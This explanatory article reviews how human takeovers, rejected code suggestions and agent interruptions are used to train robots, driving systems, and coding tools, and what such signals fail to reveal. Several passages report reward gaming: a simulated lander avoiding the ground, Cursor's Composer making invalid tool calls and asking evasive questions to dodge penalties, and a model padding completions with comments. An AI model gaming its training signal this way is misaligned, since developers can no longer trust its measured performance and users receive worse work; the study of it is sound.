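Real drivers probably don't spread their false answers evenly. If all 200 careless drivers chose Critical, as the two forum posters often do, Tesla would have 240 Critical tags and only 21% of them would be right. If they all chose Preference, every Critical tag would be right, but Tesla would miss 10 of the 50 critical takeovers. An analyst who knew how many answers were random, and how they were split among the options, could correct the totals but wouldn't know which individual tags were false.

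The example also suggests that closing the double-tap shortcut was probably a mistake. If the 200 careless drivers had all sent empty voice notes, Tesla could have set those aside as non-answers, leaving 40 Critical tags, all correct. If the same drivers had to tap at random, they would add, on average, 2.5 correct Critical tags and 47.5 false ones. Closing the shortcut only helps if enough of the drivers who used it now answer truthfully, which Tesla could check by comparing a sample of their answers with the recordings.

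## Robots and driving systems trained on human takeovers

Tesla hasn't explained how takeovers change its software, but robotics researchers publish their training methods in detail. These methods train a policy, the part of the software that chooses an action in each situation. In most of these methods, nobody asks people why they took over. The designers build a guess about the reason into the training rule, usually by treating every takeover as the correction of a mistake.

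### Copying the human and discarding the robot's last two seconds

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, introduced an influential early version called Sirius. An operator watches a robot arm do jobs such as inserting gears or packing coffee pods, and takes control when the robot has made a mistake or seems about to make one. The software then sorts every recorded step into one of four classes and trains the policy to copy the recorded actions, giving each class its own weight:

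weight = share wanted in training / share in the log

Liu and colleagues wanted half of the training to come from human actions during takeovers, and none from the robot's 15 actions before each takeover. Demonstrations that people gave before the robot started work keep their original share, and the robot's other actions make up the rest. With the invented shares below, one human action during a takeover would count about 11 times as much as an ordinary robot action.

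| Class | Share in the log | Share wanted | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Human actions during takeovers | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Robot's 15 actions before each takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Robot's other actions | 65% | 30% | 0.46 |

The 15 actions last about two seconds, roughly the operator's reaction time. The rule therefore assumes that the person saw a failure coming, that the robot's last two seconds led to it, and that the person's response is worth copying.

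These assumptions worked well in the experiments. Sirius improved success rates by 8% in simulation and 27% on real robots compared with the best earlier methods, and performance fell when Liu and colleagues removed the special treatment of any class. But each task had only one operator, and they acknowledge that this person's skill and tolerance for risk could have biased the results.

The same rule would handle the late driver from 08:14:07 badly, discarding two seconds of good driving and giving her speeding five times its normal weight. Sirius can also save memory by deleting the recordings with the fewest interventions first. In the experiments this worked at least as well as keeping everything, but with an impatient operator it would fill the memory with takeovers made out of impatience.

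### Extending one takeover into the predicted future

A takeover shows what the person did at one moment, but the policy may repeat its mistake in the moments that follow. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) presents Predictive Preference Learning (PPL), a method meant to correct the policy's behavior in those later moments too.

In a driving simulator, the software predicts where the car will be over the next second if its steering and acceleration stay the same. It draws this path on the screen, and the person takes over if the path looks wrong. Suppose the car is heading for a barrier and the person steers left. The software creates a preference pair that ranks steering left above the car's own action. It then copies the pair to the next four predicted positions, on the assumption that the person would still prefer to steer left there. Each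 step of human control produces five pairs, so a one-second takeover of ten steps produces 50. The policy learns from these pairs and also copies the human's actions.

The number of predicted positions, L, involves a trade-off. Under certain technical conditions, Cai and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse the trained policy can perform than the human:

performance gap = O(√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist)

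Here ε is how much worse the trained policy fits the pairs than the human's own policy would. δ_pref is how far the copied preferences differ from what the person would have done at each predicted position, and δ_dist is how far the situations in the pairs differ from those the car encounters. A larger L reduces δ_dist by covering more of the situations ahead, but it increases δ_pref by applying one human action to moments it may not suit. In the driving simulator, L = 4 (less than half a second) worked best.

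With real people supervising, PPL reached a 76% success rate after 10,000 steps, of which humans controlled 2,900. The best competing method reached 46% and needed 4,900 human steps. In a separate test with a simulated supervisor, success fell from 81% to 36% when the policy only copied the preferred actions at the predicted positions, so training needed the rejected actions too.

Cai and colleagues interpret a takeover as a sign that the car's planned action would lead somewhere "unsafe or undesirable", which covers almost any motive. They told their five participants to intervene when the predicted path looked unsafe, illegal or "inconsistent with their desired actions", and to put safety first and their personal driving preferences second. The simulated supervisor took over if it predicted that the car would crash or leave the road, but also if the car's average speed was too low.

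The training data therefore mixed safety corrections with preference and convenience overrides by design, and every takeover step produced the same kind of pairs. The simulated supervisor's program could easily have stored which condition triggered each takeover, but the pairs contain only the situation and the two actions. The theorem doesn't help separate the three kinds of override either. It is about how closely the policy matches the human's performance, and Cai and colleagues assume that the human always knows the best correction.

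### The effort of stepping in

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the decision to take over explicitly. They argue that a person is more likely to stop a robot arm from hitting a glass jar than a plastic one, because the likely damage is greater. The person also has to predict what the robot will do, since it doesn't announce each action first. For a given human action, their formula is

P(take over) = Φ(Q(human's action) − Q(robot's expected action) − c)

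Q is the value of an action, or how well things are likely to go after it, and c is the effort of intervening. Φ turns the result into a probability, so 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 84% and −1 becomes 16%. The full model averages this over the actions the person might take. If the human's action is worth 2 more than the robot's, the person takes over 84% of the time when c is 1 but only 16% of the time when c is 3, usually leaving the fault uncorrected.

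When nobody intervenes, the learning algorithm treats this as evidence only that the robot's action wasn't worth the effort of correcting. This is a weaker and more realistic assumption than that the action was ideal.

However, c accounts for convenience only as a reason not to take over. It explains why a busy person leaves a small fault alone, but not why someone takes over to save time. The late driver gets there sooner by switching the automation off, so for her c should arguably be negative. If the designer has fixed c at a positive number, the learner will tend to infer from her takeover that driving faster was much better for the task.

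The size of c matters even when the motive is simple. If a person takes over half the time in some situation, the formula implies that their action is better than the robot's by c. Suppose the designer sets c to 3, but the true value is 1 because the person already has a thumb on the controller. From the frequency of takeovers alone, the learner would estimate the robot's fault at three times its true size. The person's recorded actions provide some further evidence, but the decision to step in doesn't show whether the fault was serious or the intervention was easy.

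Korkmaz and Bıyık set the effort term c by hand for each task instead of measuring effort. Its values range from 3 in a moon-landing game to 150 in a button-pressing task, but they can't be compared because the scale of Q differs so much between tasks. In simulation, they tuned c to keep interventions below 30% of the time, so it partly controls how often the simulated human intervenes.

The model still predicted real behaviour fairly well. Ten people supervised a robot arm that was putting an eight-sided block through a matching hole, with no instructions on how often to intervene. The model predicted their interventions better than an ordinary neural network or always guessing that nobody would step in. But it uses only the current situation, so it can't represent a supervisor who waits to see whether the robot will recover.

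### What a stalled robot tells the person watching

Waiting turns out to matter a great deal. In the *Q-OIL* study, eight people who were used to controlling robots remotely supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it learned. The researchers also trained an expert policy for each task and used it to estimate the value of every situation, which depends on how many steps an expert would need to finish from there. They could then measure progress as the change in value over the last k steps:

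progress = V(now) − V(k steps ago)

Just before takeovers, the robot's individual actions were about as good as at other times, but its progress had levelled off or reversed. People seemed to be reacting to a stretch of unproductive behaviour, which a formula based only on the present moment would miss.

A simple model based on this finding assumes that a person intervenes with one probability when progress is below a threshold and another when it is above. On data not used to build it, the model predicted 61% of interventions, against 45% for a model based on the quality of single actions. But only 17.5% of the interventions it predicted happened. That is about twice the rate for random guessing, but suggests that people often watched a robot make little progress and left it alone.

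The study's procedure may have strengthened the link with stalling. According to its appendix, participants intervened when they judged the robot "unsuccessful or making insufficient progress". If the researchers instructed them to do this, the study partly measured how well they followed that instruction.

An operator may take over a stalled robot because it has failed, because the operator is impatient, or both. A gripper that has jammed against the table will never finish, so freeing it is an error correction. A gripper that is slowly lining itself up may succeed in another five seconds, and taking over then is a convenience override. The value estimate can't distinguish these cases because it measures how quickly an expert could finish from that point, not what this robot would have done without the takeover.

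The researchers could answer that question with a simulator by copying the situation at each takeover, letting the robot continue many times without help, and counting how often it succeeds. Until someone does this, the most likely answer is that some takeovers rescue a stuck robot and others only hurry a slow one, in proportions that change during training. A robot that has barely started learning probably stalls because it is stuck, while a more capable one may only be slow. The person watching can't be sure which is happening, and may treat their own impatience as a rough sign of failure.

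Treating every stall as a failure would be riskier on the road. A car waiting for a pedestrian to cross makes no progress, but it is doing what it should, so a driver who takes over at that moment may not be correcting a mistake.

*Q-OIL* also measured how unreliable the corrections were. Depending on the participant, the human's action was better than the robot's in 51.8–69.9% of corrections. The paper estimates that actions during takeovers left the robot needing 3.16 times as many steps to finish as the best action would, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary demonstrations. In 30.1% of takeovers, the person left the robot further from its goal than before.

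Some of these corrections may be better than their scores indicate. The expert policy had learned one way to do each task, so a person could lose points for a different solution, such as grasping an object from the other side. People also take over in awkward situations, where anyone's actions are likely to be clumsy. Even so, knowing why someone intervened isn't enough to know whether the robot should imitate them.

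The problem is worse with robots that are harder to control. *ROVE* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots with dexterous hands, describes operators who hesitate or pull the robot's hand back at the start of a takeover while they adjust to its posture. A policy trained to copy everything the operators did performed worse than one trained only on demonstrations. In one comparison on a whiteboard-erasing task, the robot succeeded 65% of the time when the penalty for failure came after the operator's adjustment, and 50% when it came at the start of the takeover.

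The training method in *Q-OIL* treats human actions as suggestions. It adds a small bonus for these actions to the reward for completing the task, so the robot tries similar actions but can drop them if they don't lead to success. The software keeps a separate value estimate without the bonus, because otherwise the bonus would spread back to the mistakes that prompted the takeover and teach the robot to repeat them. A two-armed robot trained this way put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of trials, while one trained with the strongest competing method never succeeded.

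This approach should limit the damage from an impatient takeover, since the bonus has less influence as takeovers become rarer. But it needs a separate signal that the task succeeded, which is easy to define for putting a bottle in a pocket and much harder for driving comfortably.

### Why avoiding takeovers isn't enough

A developer could ignore the human's actions and train the system only to avoid takeovers. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows why this can fail even if every takeover is justified. For example, if a driver brakes only when the car gets too close to another vehicle, the car can avoid every takeover by staying parked.

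Their argument starts by describing a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. These frequencies can serve as the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies form a many-sided solid. If d(s, a) is the frequency of action a in situation s, and φ(s, a) is the chance that a person intervenes there, then

expected interventions = Σ d(s, a) · φ(s, a)

This is a weighted sum of the coordinates, so the policies with the fewest interventions form one face of the solid, which may be as small as a single corner. That face contains only the best policy if the supervisor stops the robot whenever it departs from the best action. If the supervisor objects to only one dangerous action, the face is very large, and most policies on it may be useless.

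Pronovost and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated moon lander. Their artificial supervisor stopped the lander when it descended too fast near the ground. RLIF, an earlier method that scores each intervention as −1, produced landers that avoided interventions by staying away from the ground.

Their own method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), adds a second source of information: a prior policy, usually one that the robot has already learned from demonstrations. RIFT chooses the new policy π to maximize

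E[ Σ γᵗ · (−φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ω · KL(π ‖ π₀)) ]

The first term penalizes interventions. The second penalizes departures from the prior policy π₀, measured by KL divergence, which is how much two sets of probabilities differ. ω sets the strength of this penalty, and γ makes later steps count for less. When ω is small, RIFT picks roughly the policy closest to the robot's old behaviour among those that avoid interventions. The old policy was aimed at landing, so the new one lands too, but more gently.

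In the main moon-landing test, RIFT succeeded 99% of the time and RLIF 62%. When the supervisor reacted 32 steps late, RIFT still succeeded 99% of the time, but RLIF almost never succeeded. When the supervisor had an 80% chance of wrongly stopping a typical successful attempt, RIFT succeeded 92% of the time and RLIF 47%.

This last result is encouraging, but the needless interventions were random. People who override for convenience or preference tend to object to the same things, such as slow driving or a short gap, so a learner can't average those objections out. In another experiment, closer to this case, the supervisor objected to descent speeds that an expert lander also used, and RIFT responded by landing more slowly than either the expert or the prior policy. It still completed the task, but it had changed acceptable behaviour to suit the supervisor.

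RIFT also depends on a useful prior. With a prior that contained no information beyond the interventions themselves, the success rate stayed near 50%. All the supervisors were simulated, so the results don't show how RIFT would work with real people.

Keeping only the safety corrections from an override log removes misleading objections, but it also leaves more policies that would never trigger an intervention. A system trained only to avoid those corrections would need to learn how to do its job from another source, such as a prior policy or the preference overrides that the developer set aside.

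### Finding a cause before training

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, try to identify the cause of a takeover before using it. They analysed 2,843 disengagements from self-driving taxis in Beijing and Guangzhou and sorted the important scenarios into four classes:

- a cyclist or pedestrian rushing across the road
- a vehicle suddenly overtaking and cutting in
- a "casual" takeover with no fault in the driving policy
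- a fault elsewhere, such as rubbish on the road that the sensors missed

To find the cause, the software looks for road users whose behaviour was rare in the driving policy's training. A prediction model trained on the policy's past experience generates 1,000 possible positions for each road user one second later. If the road user's actual position has a probability below 0.01%, the software marks the behaviour as unfamiliar. It searches the recording before the takeover and treats each road user's first unfamiliar moment as the start of the cause. If it finds no unfamiliar behaviour, it classes the takeover as casual and drops it.

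The cases that remain become training exercises in a simulator. In some runs, the cyclist rushes out as in the recording, and the traffic then reacts to what the car does. In others, the cyclist starts reacting earlier and usually doesn't rush out, so the car doesn't learn to be overcautious around every cyclist.

Zhou and colleagues rebuilt 100 cases from each of the first two classes and trained on no more than 5% of them. In the results below, a car passes if it neither collides nor gets stuck.

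| Training method | Person rushes across | Vehicle cuts in |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the recording | 45% collide, 55% pass | 42% collide, 58% pass |
| Pick the start of the cause at random | 12% collide, 49% pass | 35% collide, 50% pass |
| DRARL | 0% collide, 82% pass | 6% collide, 81% pass |

Training from the point where the trouble started clearly helped. Training from the moment of the takeover brought almost no improvement, because the car had already made its mistake by then. Sirius assumes a fixed delay of two seconds, while DRARL searches for the actual start of the trouble. The DRARL car was probably still somewhat too cautious, since it got stuck in 18% of the tests with a person rushing across.

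The evidence that DRARL can recognize casual takeovers is much weaker. Zhou and colleagues treated 2,400 frames of normal driving as casual takeovers, and the software correctly found no cause in 92.5% of them. This rose to 99.7% when they counted only road users within 20 metres. But nobody had taken over in those frames, so the test shows only that the software rarely raises a false alarm in ordinary traffic. When the software finds no safety cause for a real takeover, there may still have been one.

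DRARL would probably drop all four of the takeovers at 08:14:07. In three of them, no other road user had done anything strange. The driver who missed the turning was correcting the car's own mistake, another driver disliked the gap, and the third was late. The fourth takeover, involving the cyclist about to swerve, is the worrying case because the sensors missed the cyclist, so the recording contains no movement to analyse.

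If a driver takes over because the sensors missed a cyclist, leaving that takeover out makes sense when training a driving policy, which can't avoid a cyclist it has no data about. But the engineers responsible for the sensors need to see it, and DRARL would have dropped it along with the takeover by a driver who was late for work. Someone would have to watch the video of the dropped takeovers to find it.

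## Accepted and rejected code suggestions

Code-completion tools offer a suggestion whenever a programmer pauses, usually as grey text at the cursor. The programmer can press Tab to accept it or keep typing. When the programmer turns down a suggestion, the log shows the suggested code but often not whether they read it, whereas a recording of a driver's takeover at least shows the road. These tools produce far more data than driving does, and companies already train on it.

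### What the editor records

In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024) studied two weeks of logs from 535 people at Microsoft who used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Each entry held the time, the suggestion, the prompt (the nearby code that Copilot sent to its model) and the event (shown, accepted or rejected). Copilot showed 168,807 suggestions, and the programmers accepted about a fifth of them. Copilot counted a suggestion as rejected whenever the programmer kept typing.

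Newer software records more detail. Microsoft's source code for the editor VS Code classifies each suggestion as accepted, rejected or ignored, and counts only a deliberate action as a rejection. For an ignored suggestion, the editor records whether a newer one replaced it and whether the user typed something different. It also records when a user accepts only the first word or line.

A field called "reject reason" may not contain a person's reason. Zubiaga and MrSubidubi, in *edit prediction*, added such a field to the editor Zed. Its values include "Canceled" (a newer request overtook this one), "Empty" (the model proposed no edit) and "Replaced" (a newer prediction took its place). None of the six values describes a motive, but Zed also records whether the prediction appeared on the screen.

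Suppose that five programmers each see a suggestion and type something else. An older log would record five identical rejections.

| Why the programmer typed something else | Class |
|---|---|
| The code would expose customers' passwords | Safety correction |
| The code adds up an invoice wrongly | Error correction |
| The code works, but the team writes such things differently | Preference override |
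| Checking the code would take longer than writing it | Convenience override |
| The programmer was already typing and never read it | Arguably not an override |

The ordinary log leaves out much of what decides whether programmers accept a suggestion, including what they are doing at the time. In an earlier study by Mozannar's team, 21 programmers reviewed their own sessions and labelled what they had been doing at each of 1,096 suggestions. A model that predicted acceptance from the log alone was right 61.9% of the time, and adding the programmers' labels raised this to 83.6%.

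Editors can also look at what the programmer eventually wrote. AI Engineer (2026) describes an experiment at Zed with "settled data", in which the editor waits until the programmer stops changing a passage and then saves the result. This can show that a rejected suggestion was nearly right. But programmers change their plans, and a coding agent may rewrite the whole passage, so a sensible prediction can later look wrong. Microsoft's *NES Expected Edit Capture Feature* describes a more direct method, an optional VS Code setting that lets users who reject a suggestion record the edit they wanted. This provides a correction, but only from users who turn the setting on.

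### How Cursor Tab learns from acceptance

Cursor is a code editor whose Tab model predicts the user's next edit, and it handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains this model on users' responses. They illustrate the method with a model that should make a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. The reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, then

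expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximizes the reward makes no suggestion below that point, without needing a separate estimate of p. During training, the model varies its suggestions somewhat at random, and the training algorithm makes those that earned high rewards more likely. The calculation works only with responses to the current version of the model, so Cursor has to keep releasing new versions. Each round of release and data collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

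The reward depends only on whether people accept the code, which can differ from whether the code is good. Suppose a sound suggestion tends to appear when people are in the middle of typing a line, so most keep typing and only 20% accept it. Another suggestion gets rid of an annoying connection error by switching off a security check, and 60% accept it.

| Suggestion | Chance of acceptance | Expected reward |
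|---|---|---|
| Sound, but people type on | 20% | −0.05 |
| Insecure, but convenient | 60% | +0.35 |

Training on this reward would teach the model to withhold the sound suggestion and show the insecure one. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more edits, but neither would reveal a security flaw.

More detailed records could correct both results. Suppose 50 of every 100 people who see the sound suggestion never read it. If Cursor scored those 50 cases as 0, the total reward from the other 50 would be 20 × 0.75 − 30 × 0.25 = 7.5, and the average over all 100 would rise to +0.075. But the model would no longer learn to withhold suggestions while people are busy typing, which is a useful behavior. For the insecure suggestion, Cursor could run a security scanner and subtract 0.6 from the reward whenever a user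 accepted flawed code. The expected reward would then be 0.6 × 0.15 − 0.4 × 0.25 = −0.01, just low enough for the model to withhold the suggestion. The scanner would have to find the flaw, because the user's response doesn't reveal it.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of opportunities stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The improvement came from showing fewer suggestions that people would have rejected.

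GitHub has published similar figures for the first three updates to Copilot's next edit suggestions, which also predict changes elsewhere in a file. The last column below is the product of the two reported changes.

| Update | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot, first update | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, second update | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
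| Copilot, third update | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

The third Copilot update raised the acceptance rate most, but users probably accepted slightly fewer edits in total. The update may still be an improvement, since unwanted suggestions break people's concentration and users hid suggestions 25.6% less often. Neither company's figures measure whether the accepted code was correct or secure, or whether the model had stopped offering suggestions that users needed.

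Users also disagree about how often they want suggestions. Some told GitHub that the next-edit model made suggestions too readily, while others wanted them immediately and continuously. GitHub responded with a default meant to suit most people, partly by training the model on more examples where no edit was needed. One user's rejections may therefore have reduced how often the model made suggestions to another user who liked it as it was.

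### Why acceptance was a poor target for GitHub

A tool can raise its acceptance rate by suggesting less code at a time. Someone who would reject a ten-line function because of a mistake in line seven may accept line one. Mozannar and colleagues tested this by training a model to predict acceptance and applying it to 164 programming problems with known solutions. For each problem, the model scored every opening piece of the solution, from the first token (a word or part of a word) to the full text. When the prompt included at least one line of the solution, the highest-scoring piece was in the first fifth of the text for over 60 problems, and was a single token for at least 40. Copilot may have shown mostly short suggestions in the training data, which could explain part of this.

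GitHub found the same problem in Copilot. It explains in *The road to better completions* that it originally tuned Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, which could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also measures how many characters users accept and then keep. A later model raised this figure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

Under the new approach, an early model that GitHub trained by reinforcement learning over-optimized for longer completions and padded them with comments, so the company added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

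Retained code is better evidence than a Tab press, because it excludes suggestions that people accept and then delete. But people also keep code with flaws that nobody notices. The insecure suggestion in the example above could score well on both measures for months.

### Composer and the edits it avoided

Cursor has since applied this method to Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people using the current version, turns their responses into rewards and updates the model. It then tests the new version before releasing it. Cursor trains on real users because they are much harder to simulate than the computer that runs their code.

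To check the results, Cursor gave different users different versions of Composer 1.5. With the improved version, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and responses came 10.3% faster. Kept edits and follow-up messages are better signs of satisfaction than a single keypress, but each can still reflect several motives. Users may remove an edit because it broke something or because they changed their minds about the feature, and they may complain about a dangerous command or a variable name.

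Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores without doing better work. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which Composer had made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

In the other exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so code it didn't write could not lower its score. Asking a question was a safe way to avoid a negative reward, as making no suggestion is for the Tab model. The share of responses with edits fell, and would have collapsed if Cursor had not noticed and changed the reward. The simulated moon lander avoided interventions in much the same way, by staying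 off the ground.

This exploit is hard to remove without also discouraging useful questions, because asking before a risky edit is often right. If a request to "clean up the database" could mean deleting customer records, Composer should ask which records the user means. Jackson and colleagues want it to ask when a request is ambiguous. To tell useful questions from evasive ones, Cursor would need to know whether the answer could have changed what Composer did, and it can't learn this from a count of edits.

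Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide from real users than from a simulated test, and that each exploit in effect becomes a bug report. The argument is convincing when the exploit annoys people or changes a number that Cursor watches, as happened with the drop in edits. It is much less convincing for a security flaw that users don't notice. They keep the edit and don't complain, so both measures improve.

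Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to come less often but to be clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a complete result. That feedback may show more clearly whether the user is satisfied, but a single rejection could cover a bug in one file, an unwanted style in another and a two-hour wait. Users can also interrupt an agent or refuse it permission before it finishes, which leaves a more specific record.

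### What GitHub may train on

Since 24 April 2026, GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) has allowed the company to train its models on Copilot data from individual users on the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless they opt out.

GitHub's list of the data it may use includes suggestions that the user "accepted or modified", thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, the user's inputs, the code around the cursor, comments, file names and the way the user moves around a project. The list doesn't mention rejected suggestions, but it does include "interactions with Copilot features", which is broad enough to cover them. The new terms also cover Copilot's outputs without limiting them to accepted ones. So GitHub can probably train on rejected suggestions, though it hasn't said that it does.

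If GitHub used only accepted and modified suggestions, it would lose the cases where a programmer spotted a serious flaw and rejected the code. A modified suggestion is easier to learn from because it supplies both the worse version and the better one for a preference pair, while a rejection supplies only the worse version unless GitHub also uses the code the programmer wrote instead.

The policy exempts Copilot Business and Enterprise customers, repositories that belong to enterprises, and anyone who opts out. Users who had already refused to let GitHub collect this data for product improvement remain opted out. Student and teacher accounts are also exempt, according to ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy*. GitHub doesn't train on code stored in private repositories, but it may use code from them that Copilot processes while someone is working.

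These exemptions protect customers, but they also limit what can be learned from the data. Companies with strict security reviews and house styles are probably more likely to have business accounts, so their programmers' rejections would be missing. Data from Microsoft's own employees, which GitHub already uses, may fill part of the gap. GitHub reports that this data brought "meaningful improvements", citing a higher acceptance rate in several programming languages.

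### What predicts a rejection

A programmer's habits predict rejections well. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed about 66,000 suggestions made to 113 developers on 12 projects at a large technology company. They looked for features that differed between accepted and rejected suggestions, then trained a small neural network to predict a developer's response before the suggestion appeared.

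The network's predictions were right 97.3% of the time. But the published error rates imply that developers rejected about 90% of the suggestions in the test, so a program that always predicted rejection would have scored about 90%. The network scored an impressive 92.2% on a second test, which had equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions, so guessing would have scored 50%.

None of the network's inputs described the suggestion's content. The two most important were the version of the editing software, which roughly tracked the version of the AI model, and the share of suggestions that the developer had recently accepted. A rejection is therefore weak evidence against the code if the developer accepts almost nothing, but worth investigating if the developer accepts most suggestions. A filter based on this network could also hide an important security fix from a developer just because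 they rarely accept suggestions.

The content of a suggestion may still matter. Jiang and colleagues measured only simple properties, such as a suggestion's length and its similarity to the code before it. They acknowledge that the most important factor, whether the code matches what the developer wants to do, can't be observed when the tool makes the suggestion. Mozannar and colleagues used a richer numerical description of the code, along with Copilot's confidence. When they removed the information about the suggestion, their model's score for ranking accepted suggestions above rejected ones fell from about 0.8 to 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

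The company also gave Jiang and colleagues 25 written comments from developers. One developer rejected suggestions because they came too slowly, and several did so because they came too often. Another asked for the tool to wrap lines longer than 120 characters. These complaints are about convenience and style, but 25 comments are far too few to estimate how common each reason is.

### What developers say when they reject a review

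Automated code review provides better evidence about reasons, because developers often reply in words. CodeRabbit is an AI tool that comments on pull requests, the changes that programmers submit for review. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, collected 31,073 of its comments with developers' replies. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%. The 17,500 rejections divide as follows.

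| Reason for rejecting the comment | Share of rejections |
|---|---|
| **Valid, but at odds with the team's practice** | **42.0%** |
| The developer had chosen a weaker design on purpose | 23.7% |
| The developer preferred another way | 18.3% |
| **Invalid** | **58.0%** |
| The problem didn't exist | 43.3% |
| The comment was outside the purpose of the change | 10.0% |
| Someone had already dealt with the issue | 4.7% |

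In one case, CodeRabbit recommended error handling for a new function, and the developer replied that they didn't intend to add any "during this prototype phase". Under the categories used for other overrides, this rejection was mostly for convenience, because the advice was reasonable but following it would have slowed the developer down.

The "invalid" group also includes comments that may describe real problems but are outside the purpose of the change or about issues that someone is already fixing. Only the 43.3% about problems that didn't exist were clearly wrong about the code. If CodeRabbit's developers trained it with the same penalty for every rejection, more than half of the penalties could be for comments that were technically correct.

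Lin and colleagues labeled 297 comments by hand and had a language model, GPT-5.1, label the rest. The model's labels agreed well with the human ones (a kappa of 0.74). But the model had to choose a single main reason for each rejection, and the labels largely rely on the developer's account. If a developer wrongly insisted that a real flaw was harmless, the study would probably count CodeRabbit's warning as a false alarm.

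Lin and colleagues also left out comments that drew no reply, which were about 91% of the 332,693 CodeRabbit made in these projects. Developers who agree with a comment may fix the code without replying, while those who disagree may be more likely to reply and explain why, so the true rejection rate could be well below 56.3%. The breakdown of reasons also shouldn't be applied to code completion, where people reject suggestions in passing and many never read them.

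Over the two years of data, the share of rejections due to invalid comments fell by about 0.3 percentage points a month, and the share due to clashes with the team's practice rose by the same amount. CodeRabbit was probably making fewer technical mistakes, so a larger share of rejections reflected what developers wanted. A training rule that treats every rejection as a fault therefore becomes less accurate as the tool improves.

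Lin and colleagues also trained models to predict which comments developers would reject, and suggested using these models to block unhelpful comments before developers see them. That would save developers time, but it would also block valid warnings that busy developers tend to dismiss, including some that a more careful reviewer would want to see.

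## Interruptions and permission prompts in coding agents

A coding agent edits files and runs commands on the user's computer, sometimes for most of an hour without a break, whereas a code-completion tool only suggests text. Users can override the agent at several points, and the record differs depending on when they do. For example, a developer might ask an agent to clear out old test data, and the agent might be about to delete a table from the live customer database. If the agent shows a permission prompt first, the developer can refuse. If it doesn't, the developer can stop it partway through or complain after discovering the damage.

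| Record | When the user acts | What the log holds |
|---|---|---|
| Refused permission | Before the action | The command and the answer |
| Interruption | While the agent is working | What the agent was doing when it stopped |
| Objection in the next message | After the agent has finished | The user's words |

The developer's motive is the same in all three cases, but the agent's settings and how closely the developer was watching determine which record captures it.

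### Why people interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) lists common reasons for interruptions of Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent, based on a sample of 500,000. The last column of the table below matches these reasons to the four classes of override.

| Reason for interrupting | Share | Most likely class |
|---|---|---|
| To give missing technical context or corrections | 32% | Error correction |
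| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | Convenience override |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% | Convenience override |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing or deployment | 7% | Preference override |
| To change the requirements | 5% | Preference override |
| Not listed | 32% | Unknown |

These classes are only rough. Stopping an agent that has hung corrects an error, while stopping a slow one only saves time. "Excessive" could mean that the agent wrote too much or changed files it should have left alone. A user who changes the requirements isn't correcting the agent.

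None of the five is a safety reason, but people may still interrupt Claude Code to prevent harm. Telling the agent that a database is live supplies missing context, and it may also prevent a disaster. A developer who insists on deploying the code personally may be guarding against an outage. Other safety corrections may be among the 32% of interruptions that the list leaves out.

Anthropic's labelling method also favours common reasons over rare ones. Claude analysed each interruption along with the surrounding session, then grouped similar reasons together. Staff merged some closely related groups and edited their names. They describe the list as incomplete, and privacy rules kept them from inspecting the underlying sessions by hand, so the reasons are inferred. If one interruption in 500 prevented serious damage, the sample would contain 1,000 such cases, but they would be unlikely to appear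 in a short list of common reasons.

Experienced users interrupted Claude Code in about 9% of turns (a turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Experienced users also let the agent run without any approvals more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did it in over 40%.

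Anthropic explains that new users tend to check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt the agent later, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. This is sensible, although experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. If this is right, when a new user and an experienced user object to the same command, the log will often show a denied permission from the new user and an interruption from the experienced one. A company that trained only on interruptions would learn mostly from its experienced users.

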